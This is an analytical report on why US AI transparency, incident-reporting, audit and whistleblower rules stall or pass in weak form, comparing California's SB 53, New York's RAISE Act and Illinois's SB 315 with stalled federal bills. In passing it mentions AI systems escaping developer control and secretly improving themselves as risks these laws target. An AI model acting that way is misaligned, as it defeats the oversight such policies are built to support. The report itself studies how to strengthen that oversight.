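# Why AI transparency and incident-reporting rules stall, pass in weak form or stay contested

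## What uncertainty-reducing policies are and why they looked easy to adopt

Uncertainty-reducing policies are laws and public programmes that mainly produce information about how people use artificial intelligence (AI), what risks its developers have found, and what has gone wrong. They include laws that require a company to report a dangerous malfunction, but not laws that forbid it to release the model. Some writers use the term "evidence-seeking policy" instead, and the AI researcher Stephen Casper and his co-authors have listed 15 objectives for it. Many of the measures apply only to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by the amount of computation used to train a model, often with a cut-off of 10^26 operations, and sometimes by revenue as well.

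Such measures looked easy to adopt. Researchers who think superintelligence will probably arrive within a decade have endorsed them, and so have researchers who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. A disclosure requirement is also less burdensome for a company than a licensing requirement or a ban. Yet *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that in December 2026 American states were still writing their own rules because Congress had passed no comprehensive law. At the Washington panel it covered, a Republican legislator from Utah, the head of a technology trade association and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it.

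### The measures and what each reveals

Six kinds of measure make up most of the family:

- Incident reporting is a duty or a channel for telling an authority about harms, near misses or losses of control. It reveals what goes wrong in practice.
- A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it identifies and manages severe risks. Outsiders learn from it what the company has committed itself to do.
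- In an independent audit, an outside body checks that account and the company's conduct, and so finds out whether the company keeps its commitments.
- Whistleblower protection bars an employer from punishing staff who disclose dangers. It brings out what people inside the company know and managers have not made public.
- A safe harbour shields outside researchers from lawsuits and account bans when they test a model in good faith. Their work turns up flaws that the developer missed.
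- Government monitoring means that a public agency tests models and gathers data itself. The agency learns about capabilities that bear on public safety, including details too sensitive to publish.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) distinguishes transparency requirements, under which a company publishes information, from reporting requirements, under which it gives information to a government agency. Publication lets academics, civil society groups and independent researchers examine the material, but it can expose trade secrets. A report to an agency can be more detailed, provided the agency can store it securely and has staff who understand it. Winter and Bullock, legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, think state governments mostly lack this capacity. They accept state laws as a decent substitute for a federal transparency law, but they want reporting duties at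 the federal level, where the United States has no such statute.

### Why uncertainty became a policy goal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should treat uncertainty about AI as a problem in itself. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies. In their view, methods may improve quickly, but firms and institutions will take decades to adopt them, and people will stay in control. The rival view is that AI may become a superintelligence that people cannot control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will ever settle the disagreement, so they ask what a government should do when experts continue to disagree.

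"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the natural compromise between preparing for superintelligence and treating AI as a normal technology fails. Its main example is nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). If superintelligence is coming, these policies help because a government can watch a few developers more easily than many. If AI is a normal technology, they concentrate the market and make many products depend on the same few models, so a single flaw can affect all of them. Promoting open models, by contrast, helps defenders if AI is a normal technology but could release an uncontrollable system if superintelligence is coming.

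They argue that transparency, by contrast, reduces risk whichever camp is right, so neither camp has to give anything up for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply two tests to policy under deep disagreement. A policy should remain useful, or at least harmless, if its key assumptions turn out to be wrong, and it should not restrict people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. They point to the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the scholars who opposed the bill thought the state was overstepping its authority on premises they did not share. Disclosure passes both tests more easily than licensing does, so they count transparency requirements, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and legal protection for researchers among the policies that help whatever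 AI turns out to be.

Narayanan and Kapoor note in a parenthesis that policymakers will still have to balance the interests of industry against those of outsiders, which they treat as a mostly separate matter. This is a large exception to their claim, because a company can agree that more disclosure would make the world safer and still prefer to keep its own test results private. Agreement between worldviews removes one source of opposition but doesn't resolve this conflict of interest.

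Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that information can help because they distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurement settled the question. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of starting in the next decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation will do little to sharpen it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results) is like the uncertainty about the asteroid. The real risk may be zero, and research could help show whether it is.

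So they want governments to reduce uncertainty directly, for example by funding research on neglected questions such as how criminals and hostile states actually use AI. They consider the existing AI Incident Database valuable, but it draws on news reports, so it includes only incidents that journalists noticed and chose to cover. They also want governments to monitor AI in use, which may require legislation, and to tell researchers what kind of evidence would help officials decide. When judging any other AI policy, governments would also consider its effect on evidence. This criterion can favor either open or closed models. Open models make independent research easier, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers may find it easier to see what users do with it.

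The essay describes the camps' differences as "unlikely to be empirically resolved", which raises the question of what new information would be for. The case for collecting it is consistent with that view only if evidence can settle narrower questions, such as whether attackers gain much from a given model, and if those answers are enough to decide particular policies while the broader disagreement continues.

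### Agreement across the divide

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, tested the idea. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario, also from April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates towards superintelligence. Three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, wrote the essay with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who produced the first draft. The essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

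They disagree sharply about the longer term. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for "strong AGI", a system that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The policy list is nonetheless specific. All six want the law to require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They want independent auditors to evaluate models regularly during training and again at the end, and they want developers to report in detail on why they believe their systems are safe. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for independent researchers. They want governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry and to evaluate models themselves, especially where national security is at stake. They agree that rapid capability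 gains out of public view would be dangerous, so they want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, the constraints companies try to build into their models, safety incidents and related test results.

The two sides support that last point for different reasons. *AI 2027* treats secret self-improvement by AI systems as close to the central danger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such self-improvement to run into bottlenecks in the outside world, but they concede, in a passage that Asterisk reprints, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. Early news of self-improvement is valuable to them because it could change their minds.

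This agreement shows that a forecast of AI's future does not dictate a position on disclosure. It is weaker evidence about legislatures. Neither team belongs to the accelerationist camp, whose members think most AI-specific regulation slows a technology the country needs. People who support auditing in principle can also fight over every clause of an auditing bill, and the essay does not cover thresholds, penalties, deadlines or whether a federal law should displace state laws.

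### What California's experts recommended

A second group came to much the same list after a request from California's governor. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Gavin Newsom asked three senior academics and policy figures, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on governing generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) followed in June 2025, with "trust but verify" as its motto, and took no position on any particular bill.

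The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 large developers on what they disclose. Bommasani and colleagues cite its low average scores of 34% on training data, 31% on risk mitigation, and 15% on what happens once a model is in use. They recommend more public information in five areas: the sources of training data, safety practices, security against theft of the model, testing before release, and effects after release.

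The California group does not think disclosure is enough, since a developer can reveal only what it knows. Outside evaluators are more numerous, varied and independent, but companies' terms of service often forbid the testing that safety research requires, and researchers who go ahead risk losing access or being sued. In an open letter in March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour for such research, and the group supports the idea. The group also notes that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. An employee who sees a company break its own safety policy may not have witnessed anything illegal, so the group suggests that legislators consider broader protection.

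Incident reporting gets the most detailed treatment, under the medical term "adverse event reporting". A legislature has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file one, and who can read it. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and widen it as reports come in, because reporting systems in other fields have been overwhelmed by trivial reports. They would require developers to report and let users do so voluntarily. Reports would go to whichever agency already has authority over the harm, and that agency could often act without a new AI law.

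They also explain why these policies should impose little burden. Privacy, security, trade secrets and innovation can each conflict with transparency, but they judge the AI industry still too immature for more of one to require less of another. Companies already hold much of the information, and incident reporting burdens them only when an incident occurs.

The argument is plausible for the companies but less so for the state. The same chapter cites an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents. It also warns that compliance can be low even in mandatory systems, such as the one for vaccine reactions. The group also considers the risk of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces any change in conduct. To counter this, it recommends publishing as much as possible and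 deciding in advance what officials will do with the answers.

### What information is worth to people who disagree

Decision theory helps explain why opponents might want the same facts. The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decider learns something first. Suppose that restricting an AI system sacrifices 10 units of benefit and, if a suspected danger is real, prevents 100 units of harm. Someone who must decide immediately should restrict the system if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 10%, because the expected harm is then greater than the lost benefit.

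A worried legislator puts the chance of danger at 30%. With no further evidence, she restricts the system and accepts a loss of 10, because doing nothing would mean an expected loss of 30. If she could learn the truth first, she would restrict only if the danger was real, and her expected loss would drop to 3 (30% of 10). Knowing the truth is therefore worth 7 to her. Her sceptical colleague puts the chance at 2%, so he leaves the system alone and accepts an expected loss of 2. If he knew the truth, he too would restrict only if the danger was real, which would cut his expected loss to 0.2, a gain of 1.8.

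| Chance that the danger is real | Best choice without evidence | Expected loss | Expected loss if the truth comes first | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Restrict | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 10% | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2% | Do not restrict | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Both should be willing to pay for the inquiry if it costs no more than 1.8, because it could spare her a needless restriction and him a mistake. If it cost 5, she would still want it but he would not. This is one reason arguments about disclosure so often turn into arguments about compliance costs.

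The value of information depends even more on whether it could change a person's decision. If no finding could, the information is worth nothing to that person. Suppose the best available incident reports could raise the sceptic's estimate from 2% to 8% at most. He would still leave the system unrestricted, so he would be right not to pay for the reports. They would also be worth nothing to anyone who has already decided whether to restrict the system, regardless of what the reports show.

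Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the 30% or the 2%. They argue that a sound probability needs either a class of similar past events, such as the car accidents insurers use to set prices, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so the published estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor are just as doubtful about the other inputs, since nobody can reliably say what a restriction costs or even whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. The example therefore shows only the logic, which applies without any numbers as long as a person admits that some affordable piece of evidence could change the decision.

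Winter and Bullock make a related case but take it much further. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later, and they would spend almost without limit on that capacity. Their argument assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, a premise sceptics may reject. They tell readers who want much stricter rules that information laws can pass, whereas a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future. California and New York had by then passed information laws, which gave the forecast some support.

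### Not adopted, weak, or contested

Disclosure measures have nevertheless run into trouble at different stages, and the stages call for different explanations.

Some of these policies never take effect. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. By Winter and Bullock's estimate, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In Utah, a Republican's bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower rights cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called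 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but one of the bill's two lead authors was still reworking the text at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

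Other measures pass in a form that yields little information. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Other employees who discover the same danger have to rely on older California law, which covers reports of legal violations. Winter and Bullock point out that the safety documents SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require are similar to those that frontier companies were already publishing voluntarily.

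A law can also come under attack after it passes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force at the Justice Department to contest such laws in court. Under the same order, a state whose AI rules are too "onerous" loses access to some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, itself a disclosure bill, would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The November revision would let stricter state laws stand.

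## What the United States has enacted, weakened and dropped

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes frontier developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, count Illinois as the third state to act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws use "the same core regulatory template". California wrote that template, so the text of its law explains much of the other two.

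### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the broader SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a frontier developer once it begins training a model above the usual cut-off of 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including that of their affiliates.

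A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten matters. They include the thresholds at which it would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from its internal use of its models. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

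The framework need only address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

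SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what a developer promises in its framework. The developer picks its own thresholds and safeguards, but it breaks the law if it fails to follow them. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers must include only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in the system card, a technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

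Other information goes only to the state. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a summary of any risk assessment of their internal model use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All these documents are exempt from California's public records law. The public will instead get an anonymized annual summary of incidents, the first of which was not yet due in December 2026.

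The whistleblower rules cover only safety staff but protect them strongly. These employees may report a concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act on it. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

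Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident violates its reporting duty without risking this fine.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists what the bill's author gave up to meet opponents' concerns. The dropped provisions would have required independent audits from 2030, set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million, and let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final act, the Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes each year. If training becomes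 more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below 10^26 operations, and lawmakers would have to pass a new bill to cover it. The legislature acknowledges in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* called the December deal "narrower and less punitive" than the bill legislators passed in June 2025. Hochul then signed an amendment that replaced the act's text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to March 27, 2026, and describes it as closer to California's law. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

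New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches each matter, whereas New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles it. More importantly, New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, so officials could tighten some requirements without a new statute. In May, Andrew Gounardes, who had also sponsored the amendment, introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026).

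New York's reporting deadline is also shorter than California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. If a company has good grounds for suspicion on March 1 and confirms the incident on March 20, its New York report is due by March 4. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on March 20 and so has until April 4.

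Much of what New York's office learns will not be public. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish its first anonymized annual report in 2028. None of the section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mentions audits or whistleblowers.

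### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the act's annual independent audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law". The audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act starts to take effect.

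The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Pritzker signed, requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the company published. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

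The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

The audit covers compliance rather than safety. Compliance includes following the company's own framework, so an auditor could find that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. The engrossed text does not require the auditor to judge whether the promised test was good enough.

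The engrossed bill's whistleblower section copies much of SB 53, including the restriction to safety staff, but omits its rule on the burden of proof. The bill also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard, as SB 53 does for incident reports. Illinois is stricter because the federal standard must require comparable independent audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
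|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| What is published | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent |
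| Auditor | None required | None required | Independent third party, every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No section on it | Safety staff; anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

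Levi and colleagues see these laws as part of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging. Both descriptions have some basis. A company can write a single framework for all three states, since the definitions and the list of topics barely differ. But it must track different reporting deadlines, deal with three state authorities and, from 2028, pay for an audit that only Illinois requires. The company can apply the strictest deadline everywhere, so the extra burden comes mainly from the audit.

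### California's two laws on auditors

California dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 in 2025. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about the people who might carry out such audits.

California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, auditors that the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply for this status, what qualifies them, and when they can lose it. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a recognized auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the findings.

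The same text provides that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods and on changes to its governance, funding or application. Legislators will therefore learn how verifiers work, but not necessarily what they found about any model. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "landmark law" in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which also describes the framework as voluntary.

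Earlier versions offered developers a reason to volunteer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes. At first, the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption and proposed a state commission instead. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written both minimum and more advanced standards for assessing AI systems. Legislators later dropped the commission too and assigned its remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency.

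Under the final act, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Removing the presumption avoided the danger that companies would shop for a lenient certifier to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it also took away their strongest incentive to bring in an outside body. The Senate accepted the final text by 37 votes to 0.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the agency must open by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can investigate and remove offenders from the registry.

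AB 1405 was also delayed and narrowed before it was enacted. An earlier version would have started the registry in 2027 and barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version forbids auditors to seek or accept such a job during the audit. FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the bill in June 2025 and a Senate committee held it back that August. Cost may have been one reason, as the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) had just put it at $5 million to $10 million a year.

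Together the two laws set up part of an auditing profession but do not create demand for its services. They could still be useful, because Illinois will need competent auditors from 2028 and California's criteria could help companies choose them. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will have these laws to build on.

### Connecticut and the count of state bills

Connecticut's SB 5 is a broad 2026 AI law, not one devoted to frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed it at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont on May 7 to veto it. CCIA warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed the bill.

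CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, about one in nine, and its figures are widely quoted. The association wants a single national standard, and a high total helps its case. That is a reason to check what the total includes, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

Most state AI legislation probably has little to do with finding out about AI risks. Fisher Phillips observes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Others deal with deepfakes, or with how public agencies buy and use software. California has long required an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems its agencies use, but this disclosure rule applies to the state itself. Despite its name, the California AI Transparency Act concerns labels that tell viewers when AI generated an image, video or sound recording, and it would not reveal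 whether a frontier model had deceived its developer.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen California AI laws that year and calls SB 53 the first of its kind. CCIA's analysis dates from November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, so SB 53 is the only frontier safety statute that could be among its 131 enacted laws. The total is fair evidence that legislatures are busy with AI, but almost no evidence of whether they adopt policies to reduce uncertainty. A useful tally for 2026 would have to count duties on developers separately. It would include only the final RAISE Act, SB 315, the two California laws on auditors, and any disclosure duties in SB 5.

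### The federal position

Congress had enacted no equivalent by December 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office formerly called the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models, but developers take part voluntarily. A voluntary programme can still produce good information, particularly about national security, but a company can decline or withdraw when it expects an unwelcome finding.

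The bills that would create duties remain proposals. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and audits. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, also still a proposal, would protect AI company staff who report serious dangers as well as violations of law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. Bills that Congress does not pass before the new session opens on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

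Some newer proposals go well beyond requiring companies to disclose information. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal under which AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. The tests would produce information, but the plan is mainly a licensing system.

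Lau and colleagues report that House members formed a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, which has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find the cause and inform Congress. A caucus has no power to demand documents, so it will depend on what companies and agencies choose to share.

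### Where each measure stands

In the table, a measure is unadopted if it imposes no binding duty, weak if the enacted version omits something needed to produce or share the information, and contested if opponents are trying to block or displace it. A law can be both weak and contested. The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws puts all the state frontier laws at some risk, including any not yet challenged in court.

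| Measure | Class in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Weak and contested | No audit; incident reports stay confidential; federal pressure on state AI laws |
| New York RAISE Act | Weak and contested | No section on audits or whistleblowers; same federal pressure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Contested | Has an audit duty, but federal preemption could remove it before 2028 |
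| California SB 813 | Weak | No developer has to use a verifier |
| California AB 1405 | Weak | Regulates auditors but requires no audits |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Contested | Signed over a trade group's request for a veto |
| Utah's 2026 safety bill | Unadopted | Died in the state Senate after White House opposition |
| Commerce Department reporting rule | Unadopted | Dropped after President Trump revoked the order behind it |
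| FRONTIER Act | Unadopted | Still under revision |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Unadopted | Congress has not passed it |
| CAISI testing | Unadopted as a duty | Developers take part voluntarily |

Calling SB 53 weak is a judgement about how much information it yields, and a defender could fairly reply that it is the strongest such law yet in force in the country. SB 315 has the strongest case for not being called weak, but no one can be sure until its audits produce readable reports.

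The premise that these policies remain unadopted therefore still holds for Congress, but states have enacted some of them. Three states require published frameworks and incident reporting. One requires audits, though none will take place under its law before 2028. Two have whistleblower protections written for frontier AI, which cover only safety staff. Safe harbours for outside researchers have made the least progress. SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill contain none, and no heading in the RAISE Act refers to one.

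State laws can also replace federal ones better for some measures than for others. Once California makes a company post its framework online, people in other states and federal officials can read it too, so one large state can achieve much of what a national publication rule would. Confidential incident reports are not shared as widely. California's officials may pass them to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require this, and outside researchers will see only the anonymized annual summary.

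## Why federal bills stall in committee and over state law

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, Congress's most ambitious attempt at a frontier AI law. Sponsors publish such drafts for comment before they file a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) lists the main provisions. Large frontier developers would have to write risk plans before releasing new models and report critical safety incidents. The bill would write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models.

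The draft ran into trouble because it covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could claim jurisdiction over it, and because it offered federal disclosure duties in exchange for limits on state law.

### How one draft became many bills

Much of the draft had little to do with AI risk. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) counts 45 sections in it, including ones on AI lessons in schools, labor-market data and a national research resource.

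Such a bill is hard to move through the House because the Speaker sends it to every committee whose subject it touches. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a vote, and the majority party's leaders decide which approved bills reach the floor. If eight committees each had an 80% chance of approving their part and decided independently, the chance that all eight would approve would be about 17%. The Speaker can set a deadline for a slow committee, so a package that the leadership wants can still move quickly. But Bullock noted that neither sponsor appeared to have party leaders' backing.

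According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but Saxena is inconsistent about how many bills that was. She first writes that all 11 cleared the committee, and later mentions only those assigned to it. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

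Obernolte and Trahan put the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the Speaker referred even this shorter bill to two committees, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

Splitting a package also makes its disclosure duties harder to pass. A member who wanted research money or teacher training could have voted for incident reporting to get it. Once those provisions had their own bills, supporters of the disclosure duties had to win a majority without that incentive.

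Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a FRONTIER hearing in November, and that the House could recombine the pieces for a floor vote in December. Broadband Breakfast's reports of November 29 mention no hearing. It reported that Trahan was still rewriting the bill and had not released the new text. On December 1, Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. With about a month of the session left, the sponsors of the combined package had not agreed on a safety text.

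The Science Committee's bills came from the same draft as FRONTIER and moved faster, which suggests that the safety provisions moved more slowly because of their content. The comparison is rough because FRONTIER went mainly to a different committee and arrived in late July.

### Whether AI bills do worse than other bills

Congress passes few bills on any subject, so one stalled bill says little about AI. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin looked at the wider record in *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They collected 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 from Congress.gov, the public database of legislation, and sorted them by where they ended up:

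| Where the bill ended up | Bills |
|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Placed on a calendar for a floor vote, then left there | 13 |
| Passed | 3 |
| Declined | 1 |

None of the three bills that passed concerned AI safety. The counts add up to 146, which leaves four bills unexplained.

Khan and colleagues report that 4.23% of AI bills reached a terminal outcome, meaning that Congress either passed or declined them, compared with 6.25% of all bills. However, their counts show four of 150 AI bills reaching one, or 2.7%. The gap between AI bills and the average is small either way, at about three bills using the published percentages and about five using the counts.

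The comparison may also understate how well AI bills do relative to others. When the data ended, Congress still had more than a year to act on bills from 2025, so counting them as stalled makes the comparison unfair unless the figure for all bills includes equally recent ones. Congress also often enacts a proposal by including it in a larger bill, which a count of separate bills can miss. The study is therefore weak evidence that Congress treats AI bills worse than others, but much better evidence that most AI bills stop in committee, usually without a vote against them.

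Khan and colleagues also used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of a bill changes its odds of stalling. They tested 12 characteristics: eight topics, the chamber where the bill began, the sponsor's party, bipartisanship and the number of sponsors. Only the number of sponsors was statistically significant (coefficient 0.81, p = 0.027). Bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, which the researchers attribute to the longer debate that a broad coalition may bring.

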